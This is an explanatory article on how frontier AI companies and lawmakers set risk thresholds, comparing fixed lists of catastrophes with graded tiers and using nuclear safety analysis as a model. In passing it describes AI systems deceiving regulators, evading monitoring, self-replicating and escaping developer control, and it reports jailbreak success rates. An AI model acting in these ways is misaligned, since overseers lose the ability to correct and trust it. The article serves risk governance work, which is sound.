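# Fixed Lists of Catastrophic Scenarios and Graded Risk Tiers in Frontier AI Risk Management

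## How AI companies decide which dangers to control

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) sets out which severe dangers it will look for in them, how it will test for those dangers, and what it will do if it finds one. These dangers include a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, or escaping its developer's control. Everyday faults, such as wrong answers, mostly fall under a company's ordinary policies.

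Developers can build a risk management framework in at least two ways. They can use a fixed list, naming a few catastrophic outcomes or scenarios and committing to control each one however unlikely it seems. Or they can use risk tiers, which are graded levels of capability or risk, each tied in advance to the safeguards that a model at that level needs. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as blocking dangerous answers or protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. People disagree about which approach works better, though the two are more compatible than they seem.

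### From one policy to a dozen

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the history. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework late the same year as Anthropic.

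The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments from sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would deem a severe risk intolerable. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay under those thresholds. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

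The signatories may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached it. Both a fixed list and a tier system can meet that condition. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work towards shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, the companies still had their own thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe these as ad hoc and thinly justified, with differences in scope, precision and even the categories of risk they address.

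Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. By December 2025, METR counted twelve signatories with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the other eight, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

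California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish a framework, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws in December 2025 and July 2026. Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit every year, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, so a description of what a company's framework requires may soon be out of date.

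### Likelihood, severity and the choice of dangers

Risk, in the sense that safety engineers use and that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adopt, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues turn this into a formula. For each route by which an attacker could cause harm, they multiply three quantities:

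$$\text{expected harm} = N \times P \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm from one success. As an invented example, 2,000 attempts a year with a 1% chance of success and $5 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $100 million a year. If a model doubles the chance of success, it adds another $100 million a year in expected harm.

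Many people are troubled that a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected harm. An insurer with thousands of such policies can treat the two alike. It is much less obvious that a society should do so when the rare event is a pandemic it cannot undo.

Companies do not in practice run every conceivable danger through such a formula. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes four features that make a danger suitable for a framework:

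- The model adds to the danger, compared with search engines and other existing tools.
- The harm could be very large. The Forum speaks of severe harm to many people or damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and mentions that the UK's national risk register calls an event catastrophic above 1,000 deaths.
- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could come too fast to stop, or prove irreversible.

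Developers may look for these dangers by starting with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and asking how a model could help cause it. Or they may start with an ability that models have or will soon have and ask what someone could do with it. Three groups of danger come up often: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in harmful ways or automate AI research.

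The credibility test is less rigorous than it sounds, because developers have no record of past AI catastrophes to judge from and rely on expert opinion and limited evidence. The Forum warns that they must avoid becoming "overly speculative". A company that says it will guard against a catastrophe regardless of likelihood has therefore usually made a rough judgement of likelihood already, in deciding to put that catastrophe on its list.

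### From capability to harm

A model's dangerous ability causes harm only if somebody uses it or the model itself acts on it. Frameworks therefore use threat scenarios, which describe how a model could help bring about a catastrophic outcome. In an example from Meta's framework, which METR reproduces, the outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario leading to that outcome, a small group of such people gains enough scientific and practical ability to succeed at complex laboratory work. A model with expert knowledge of biology, at about PhD level, would make this scenario possible.

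The chain starts with a model that contains the necessary knowledge. The group gets access to the model, extracts the knowledge, obtains materials, carries out the laboratory work, and releases the weapon, and people fall ill. The model's contribution is called uplift, the amount by which it improves the group's chance of success compared with the other tools the group could have used.

Anterola and colleagues calculate an attacker's chance of completing a chain of necessary steps by multiplying together the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If there are five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that raises the chance of one step from 50% to 90% nearly doubles the attacker's overall chance, to almost 6%. A safeguard that cuts the chance of one step from 50% to 5% makes the whole attack ten times less likely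 to succeed.

That favourable calculation holds only if the attacker has no other route. If an intruder can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each method works 30% of the time independently of the other, at least one works 51% of the time. Blocking the first completely still leaves the intruder a 30% chance. A filter on a model's answers has the same limitation if a thief can copy the model's weights and run it without the filter, which is why eleven of the twelve companies in METR's count also commit to securing the weights.

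Safeguards can act at several points on the chain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, group them by stage:

- In training, developers can remove dangerous material from the data, so that the model never learns it, or teach the model to refuse harmful requests.
- In the finished product, separate programs can detect and block dangerous outputs.
- After release, monitoring can reveal misuse.
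- Beyond the company's reach, society can make itself harder to hurt, for instance with better diagnostics and vaccines.

None of these safeguards is reliable alone. In tests from 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore use several layers, hoping that one will stop an attack that another misses.

Most frameworks require the developer to make two decisions. The developer first runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, and decides whether the results reach a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires new safeguards or a new decision. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. The evaluations provide evidence only about the model's capabilities, so the developer has to infer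 how many people would try to cause harm, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow.

### Four kinds of threshold

A developer can place its threshold elsewhere, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four options.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. Anyone with the training records can count the operations. But a smaller model trained with better methods may be more dangerous than a larger one, and a large model may be harmless, so the Forum recommends compute only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

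Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's count use them. They indicate danger more directly than compute does, and a developer can test whether a model has reached them. However, they don't account for who can use the model, for what purpose, or with which protections.

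A risk threshold is a limit that the developer sets on the estimated probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators use one when they cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. This kind of threshold is the most direct way to define how much danger is too much, but it is the hardest to apply to AI because nobody has the long experience of how frontier models fail that regulators have with aircraft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit of this kind.

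To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer names the outcomes it will not accept, writes threat scenarios that lead to them, and asks whether the model would uniquely enable one. The Frontier Model Forum gives Meta's framework as an example. The scenarios stay useful as models change, and a biology model that helps drug researchers does not cross the threshold merely because it has biological knowledge. Requiring that the model "uniquely" enable a scenario has a drawback, however. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger beyond what already exists, and the total keeps growing even though no single model crosses the threshold.

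The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise. Its members had largely adopted them by then, so the industry is partly endorsing its own practice, but the practical argument about measurement is fair.

In the frameworks that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm at a severe scale. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

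### Three design choices

Arguments about fixed lists and tiers tend to combine three questions that a company can answer separately: which harms the framework names, how many levels it has, and whether likelihood affects what the developer must do. The table shows five frameworks as they stood in late 2025, drawn from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and METR.

| Developer | Harms named | Levels | What decides a model's level |
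|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | One threshold for each harm | Capability |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Four, from low to critical | Capability |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Three, from moderate to critical | Uplift towards a named threat scenario |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Five | Capability, intended use and autonomy |
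| Cohere | Malicious use, harmful outputs in ordinary use | Four, from low to very high | Likelihood and severity in context |

All five companies work from a short list of harms, including the four that sort models into several tiers. Amazon and Microsoft name almost the same dangers and differ mainly in how finely they grade them. Meta has the most explicit list of catastrophic outcomes and also has tiers. A framework with tiers would be hard to write without a list, because the tiers have to grade some specified harm.

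The choice between a fixed list and graded tiers does not fully determine whether a company considers likelihood. Cohere includes likelihood in its grading. Microsoft's levels depend on what a model can do for a would-be attacker, and a model can reach the top one without anybody estimating how probable an attack is. A tier system may therefore account for probability no more than a fixed list does.

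Lawmakers also treat the choice of which risks to cover and the use of graded tiers as separate questions. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California requires developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them decide whether to use several tiers.

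Once these questions are apart, four real disagreements remain:

- Supporters of fixed lists want a developer to guard against a named catastrophe even when its probability looks tiny, while their critics want effort to follow the best estimate of risk.
- Tests measure dangerous abilities poorly, and it is unclear whether a graded scale or a single stark question copes better with a model that might or might not be over the line.
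- A danger that nobody wrote into the framework may get no safeguards, and people differ on whether a short list or a broader tier system is more likely to miss it.
- Companies write and revise their own frameworks under commercial pressure, which raises the question of which kind of promise is harder to water down.

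## The case for a short list of catastrophes controlled whatever their likelihood

The case for a fixed list starts with irreversible losses. An insurer can average its losses over thousands of policies, but a society cannot average out a permanent loss of control over its most capable AI systems. Supporters of a fixed list therefore want developers to stop treating such outcomes as one harm to weigh among others, a view similar to the maximin decision rule and the precautionary principle. Few go further than Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), who argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the probability of some harms has to be zero. Nobody can guarantee that for any machine. A more defensible version of the idea comes from industries where an accident can kill thousands. Engineers there promise only that the plant will survive a particular disaster if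 it happens.

The argument is stronger when the odds are unknown. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people. If its chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and if its chance is 1 in 100, the toll is 10,000. A developer that cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth will struggle to use either to decide what a safeguard is worth. Frontier AI is in roughly this position, for reasons Touzet and colleagues set out. It lacks a track record, outside researchers cannot examine the models properly, and even developers have no blueprint because they train models instead of designing them part by part. Analysts who are short of time may also underestimate the worst outcomes.

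A developer that doesn't know how likely an attack is can still ask whether its safeguards would hold if someone attempted it. The chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, reasoned similarly at the Seoul summit. In remarks reproduced in *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*, he argued that high uncertainty and high stakes call for precaution, and therefore for an international agreement on which risks are intolerable.

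A list of outcomes should also stay relevant longer than a list of abilities. A national blackout does the same damage whether the attackers used a model from 2024 or one from 2027, whereas an ability that looked alarming in 2024 may be ordinary three years later. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, provide a little evidence for this. Participants drew up a list in March 2024 that included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Cyberattacks and biological misuse were again the main concerns of their 2026 declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The threat scenarios still need updating, though, because the routes to those disasters change.

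Finally, a short list is easy to check and perhaps easy to agree on. An auditor can go through five named outcomes and ask whether the developer has shown that it can prevent each one. Rival governments may still share an interest in avoiding the same few disasters. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, describe such prohibitions as the "lowest common denominator" for states.

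### How engineers test a reactor against a chosen accident

Nuclear engineers have worked this way for decades. In deterministic safety analysis, they check that a plant can survive a required set of severe accidents, called design basis accidents, without estimating how likely those accidents are.

The standard example is a loss of coolant. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, and the fuel can melt without water around it. Engineers therefore start by assuming a leak. Under US rules, they consider breaks of many sizes in many places, up to one in which the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks in two and water pours from both ends.

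Next they assume that when the pipe breaks, the worst single failure of a safety system also occurs, such as an emergency pump not starting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, several breakdowns with one cause count as a single failure, so an engineer cannot dismiss them as an unlikely coincidence. The plant's own backup electricity must also be sufficient when the outside supply is lost and the backup system has one fault.

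The last step is a pass or fail test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* contains five conditions, most of which concern the metal tubes, or cladding, that hold the fuel:

- The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
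- The reaction between hot metal and water or steam may not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

A plant that misses any one of these conditions fails, no matter how rarely large pipes break. Engineers calculate the result with computer models, which they compare with experiments, and must allow for uncertainty in their calculations. If a company finds a mistake that shifts the predicted peak temperature by more than 50 °F, it has 30 days to tell the regulator.

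Probability still matters, but mostly at an earlier stage, when engineers decide what the plant has to survive. For earthquakes and floods, the design criteria start from the worst event on record near the site and add a safety margin to allow for how short the record is. Engineers may leave out some violent effects of a burst pipe, such as the pipe whipping about, if they can convince the regulator that a rupture is extremely unlikely. As in AI frameworks, likelihood is set aside only once an accident is on the list.

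### Aircraft, submarines and banks

Touzet and colleagues found similar tests in other industries. An aircraft manufacturer must show that its plane can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Engines rarely fail at that moment, but that does not loosen the requirement.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is stricter. It is meant to ensure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding. To certify a submarine, the Navy requires verifiable facts, such as measurements, test results and records of where materials came from. It does not accept estimates of probability, because nobody can verify them. If the evidence is missing, the Navy does not certify the submarine, however good the builder's reputation. Engineers do use probabilities to help improve designs against new hazards that lack such a record, like fires in lithium-ion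 batteries.

Banks, by contrast, mostly manage risk by estimating how likely they are to lose various amounts. Regulators in the United States and Europe add periodic stress tests, in which a bank has to show that it could withstand a fixed scenario such as a severe recession. The scenario is supposed to be plausible as well as severe.

These industries support the claim that a fixed list can be a serious safety tool, but they give less support to using one alone. All five industries that Touzet and colleagues reviewed, the fifth being cybersecurity, combine such tests with estimates of probability. The nuclear industry learned to do this through bad experience. Touzet and colleagues propose the same combination for AI.

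### What the reactor lists missed

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, American reactor safety before 1975 rested on a conservative philosophy centered on design basis accidents. The reasoning was that a plant able to survive the largest pipe break would also survive smaller problems.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took a different approach. Its analysts drew event trees, which trace what might follow from an initial fault, and fault trees, which trace a failed safety system back to its possible causes. They then assigned probabilities to the branches and added up the results, a method engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. The results pointed away from the giant pipe break and toward small leaks and operator errors, which contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown.

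The study's executive summary presented the risk to the public as comparatively small. After an outside review in 1978, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary and called the study's peer review inadequate. Wellock (2011), the commission's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that probabilistic risk assessment was dead for only two months.

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called it the worst accident in commercial nuclear power up to that time. The leak was far smaller than the one on the engineers' list. The emergency equipment could have coped with it if the operators had left it running, so an analysis of the equipment's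 capacity alone could not have revealed the problem.

Official inquiries then called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982, according to Wellock, the commission's chairman considered it important for licensing, for new reactor designs and for deciding what to inspect. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American regulators now expect operators to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the first limit would allow about one damaged core a century. Regulators kept the old list alongside these limits. The rule on the largest pipe dates from January 1974 and was still in force in July 2026.

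The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 showed another weakness of such lists, which is that they can name the right kind of event and get its size wrong. The plant's list included tsunamis, but the wave that arrived was more than twice as high as the one its defences could withstand. It flooded the backup generators, the plant lost nearly all its electricity, and three reactors melted down. Engineers call this an accident beyond the design basis. Choosing what size of event to prepare for depends partly on likelihood. Fukushima also showed that several backup generators are little better than one if a common cause, such as a flood, can disable them all.

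The American regulator, the NRC, responded with a rule on "mitigation of beyond-design-basis events". The rule requires plants to have equipment and plans for keeping the fuel cool after an extreme natural event knocks out their normal and backup power. Operators therefore prepare for the loss of power without predicting exactly how large an earthquake or flood will cause it. An AI developer could similarly prepare to withdraw a model quickly, whichever danger makes that necessary.

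### Who wants red lines for AI

In AI, the people who want a fixed list usually speak of red lines, meaning things that no developer or user may do, or that no AI system may be able to do, under any circumstances. The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing proposed an early set. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

- AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help.
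- They should not take actions that unduly increase their own power and influence.
- They should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- They should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- They should not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines.

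The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, repeats the demand and says each developer should prove this to its own government.

In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. It asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, has signed too, although it was among the companies without a published framework in METR's count.

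The Global Call leaves the exact lines to scientists and diplomats but gives two groups of examples. The first group covers how people use AI, and includes letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The second covers how AI systems behave, and includes helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, replicating without permission, and being impossible to switch off. The World Economic Forum (2025) draws the same distinction between use and behaviour.

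A short list is harder to apply than it sounds. Several of the IDAIS lines depend on words of degree, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". A regulator would have to decide how much is too much, which looks a lot like setting a capability threshold. For one of the Global Call's examples, an auditor would have to measure whether AI finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The reactor rule is easy to apply because someone settled on a limit of 2,200 °F, but red lines for AI have no such numbers yet.

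The lists also grow. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence because the organisers ran the workshops themselves. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers the same dangers but adds AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. Participants did not fully agree on its specific proposals.

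### What has come of the calls

By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the Global Call asked for. Its organisers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would produce a set of clear and verifiable lines. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for worldwide controls there, and the next Dialogue will be in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. In late November he was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

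Some governments and companies signed a joint text, the Paris Call, on November 9. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Talks on autonomous weapons challenge the idea that states can easily agree on a prohibition, since diplomats have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that on November 21, negotiators in Geneva agreed to keep talking until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Any country can block a decision in that forum, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result.

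Red lines may still work between states. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The Global Call's organisers also point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Agreement seems most likely where every government fears the outcome and none expects to gain from it. An AI-assisted pandemic might meet those conditions, but autonomous weapons do not, because the armies that build them want them. However, Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes sharp divisions among governments over which dangers matter, especially between richer and poorer countries.

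### Can anyone prove that a model will pass?

It is much harder to establish what an AI model will do than to count and weigh chemical weapons, and this is the most serious objection to copying the nuclear method. Engineers can calculate how a reactor responds to a broken pipe because they know how heat, water and metal behave, and they can check the answer in a laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how a large model behaves.

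Touzet and colleagues would like deterministic guarantees for the worst risks but concede that developers cannot yet provide them. A general-purpose model can act in so many settings, and may acquire such unexpected abilities, that nobody can write a complete and stable list of its possible accidents. Models also sometimes find ways around developers' rules, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that could be proven safe, unlike today's models.

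A developer could still apply the reactor procedure to biological weapons. The chosen accident would be that a small, determined group gets access to the model, and the further failure would be that the filter on the model's answers stops working. The model would pass if the group still could not get usable instructions. The developer can test this by hiring experts to play the group. If they get the instructions, the model has failed. If they don't, the developer knows only that these experts did not succeed in the time they had. Unlike a pipe, attackers can change their methods, and another group may try something else next month.

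A developer that cannot prove how a model will behave can still control who has it and what it is connected to. It can keep the weights on secured computers, offer a dangerous ability only to customers it has checked, or require a person to approve certain actions. A government can forbid its armed forces to connect any model to the launch of nuclear weapons, and its officials can enforce the ban without understanding how the model works. The IDAIS scientists similarly proposed that governments register the most capable models and hold "levers" to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous ones.

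Nuclear engineers rely on barriers too. They try to prevent a meltdown, but they also put the reactor inside a nearly leak-tight building in case one happens. The American design criteria require protection systems to fall into a safe state when they lose power or face extreme conditions. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a monitoring program that cuts the model off when the monitor breaks down. Inspectors could also check such measures using evidence similar to what SUBSAFE inspectors accept: who holds copies of the weights, which accounts have access, and whether the shutdown worked when staff last tried it.

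But access control cannot help once a developer has published a model's weights or a thief has copied them, because nobody can recall the copies. Even when the danger is remote, restrictions will also keep out honest users, including biologists and security engineers who could use the model to prevent the disasters on the list.

Barriers also work better for some red lines than for others. They can greatly reduce misuse, since people cannot build a weapon with a model they have no access to. They are less effective against a capable model that looks for gaps in them, because barriers consist of software and procedures that have faults. The IDAIS red line on deception is the hardest to enforce with barriers, because a developer would need some reason to doubt a model's reassuring test results before locking it away.

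## Fixed lists in company frameworks and in law

Red lines for AI are still mostly proposals, but some companies, notably Meta, and some American states have adopted lists of catastrophes that create obligations for developers. California's list is part of a law already in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All of these lists are less fixed, and depend more on likelihood, than supporters of the approach would like.

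### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes that the company "must strive to prevent". Meta's staff, with outside experts where appropriate, write threat scenarios that lead to each outcome. They then work out which abilities a model would need to play a significant part in a scenario, and design tests for those abilities. The eight outcomes fall into three areas:

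- In cybersecurity, a model makes a very damaging attack much easier or cheaper, finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, or lets criminals run fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale. Each counts only if it causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
- In chemistry and biology, people with low or moderate skill get known medium-impact weapons, highly skilled people get high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents, or highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.
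- In loss of control, people lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or to monitor its behaviour once it is running.

The loss-of-control outcomes are failures that could lead to catastrophe, rather than catastrophes themselves. Meta reasons that many paths to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few controls, and that nobody can foresee all the harms that could follow. It therefore monitors the controls, much as a nuclear inspector checks the pumps without predicting who will fall ill if they fail. This works only if losing a control leads to catastrophe. Meta assumes it eventually would, because a system that nobody can correct will at some point stop working as intended.

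In one of Meta's biological outcomes, highly skilled people get a weapon equivalent to known high-impact agents. Meta describes two scenarios that could lead to this. A well-resourced group might obtain such an agent and scale up production, or it might start with a less harmful agent and upgrade it. To be useful in either scenario, a model would need PhD-level knowledge of the relevant specialties. For the upgrade, it would also need to plan and carry out work with biological design software. Meta has not published the detailed steps because it is still working out how much it can safely share.

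Meta then tests a version of the model without safeguards. To find an upper limit on what the model could contribute, its staff may train this version never to refuse a request, and they give it tools that a real user could add. They use automated tests, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and studies of how much people achieve with the model. Where possible, they compare the scores with those of human specialists to judge whether the model would remove an obstacle that now holds such a group back.

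If the model could make a substantial contribution, Meta will not release it without strong evidence that the safeguards work. One example of acceptable evidence is a score on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses to give information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards.

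An attacker could still get many dangerous answers from a model that meets a pass mark of 40%. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs answers to ten dangerous questions, and each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success. With one attempt per question, the attacker gets all ten answers less than 1% of the time. With three attempts per question, this rises to about 52%. Meta may demand a higher score for more dangerous models, and it continues to monitor models after release, so this test is not its only defence. Still, its promise to prevent a biological catastrophe depends partly on a percentage that somebody at Meta had to choose.

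Meta also publishes pass marks for its cyber tests. It begins with simple hacking puzzles, each involving one target with few defences. A model that solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each puzzle, needs no further testing for the two outcomes that concern intrusions and software flaws. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of its individual attempts would reach 75% and trigger further testing.

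A model that sets off the alarm gets a provisional rating of "high", and Meta will not deploy it until it has tested the model on more realistic challenges. The model keeps the rating if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering any alerts, or produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, frontier models can now find critical software vulnerabilities at large scale. Once most new models can do this, the outcome is still worth preventing, but the capability test no longer separates dangerous models from the rest, so the decision depends on the safeguards.

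### Three levels within the list

Meta could have ended each test with a yes or a no. Instead it sorts models into three levels:

- At "moderate or lower", a model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Meta can release it.
- At "high", releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta can release it only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
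- At "critical", merely continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. Development can then continue only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.

One scenario is enough to put a model at a higher level, so a good result on chemical weapons cannot make up for a bad one on cyberattacks. The five conditions for cooling a reactor work the same way, because a plant can fail on any one of them.

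The levels are much less exact than those conditions. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as "a material factor" in an outcome, and "uniquely enabling" as "an essential controlling factor". Few people would call a model a material factor if it shortened a weapons project from 24 months to 22, but almost everybody would if it shortened the project to six months. Meta gives no general figure for where the line falls between those cases, so two careful reviewers could put the same model at different levels.

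Meta does not try to calculate how likely a group is to attempt an attack, but it considers likelihood in other ways. Being "plausible" is one of its four conditions for putting an outcome on the list. For loss of control, Meta also measures a model's tendency to misbehave, because a model that can deceive is not necessarily likely to do so. Its example criteria include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents.

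Meta's rules become stricter when it cannot estimate likelihood. A new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound" can put a model at the critical level. A model can also fail a test of whether it evades monitoring just because Meta cannot rule out that ability with reasonable confidence. These rules are the closest Meta comes to the precautionary argument for fixed lists, in which ignorance about the odds is a reason for more protection.

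### How Meta's list changed in fourteen months

Meta published the first version, *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. Under that version, a model reached the high or critical level mainly by uniquely enabling a threat scenario. This wording allowed many models to each add a little danger. The 2026 version makes "substantially contribute" the main standard instead, so a model that helps an attacker without being essential can now require safeguards. It also adds loss of control, which the earlier list omitted.

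At the same time, Meta softened the response required at each level. The instruction for critical-risk models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new version therefore covers more models but requires Meta to do less about the most dangerous ones. Which change matters more depends on how strictly Meta judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

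Supporters of fixed lists expect outcomes to stay relevant while abilities change, and Meta gives the same reason for its approach. Fourteen months is a short trial, but it offers some support. In that time, the wording of the outcome about medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with little skill barely changed, while the instructions attached to the levels changed more.

Meta may remove an outcome that no longer meets its conditions or add one in a new area, and it reviews the framework at least once a year. It has already named candidates for addition, including nuclear and radiological risks and AI control of physical machinery such as drone swarms. These will not trigger the framework's safeguards until Meta has better ways to measure them.

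### One definition in three states

California's legislators took a different approach to the size of a catastrophe and put numbers on it. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

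- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

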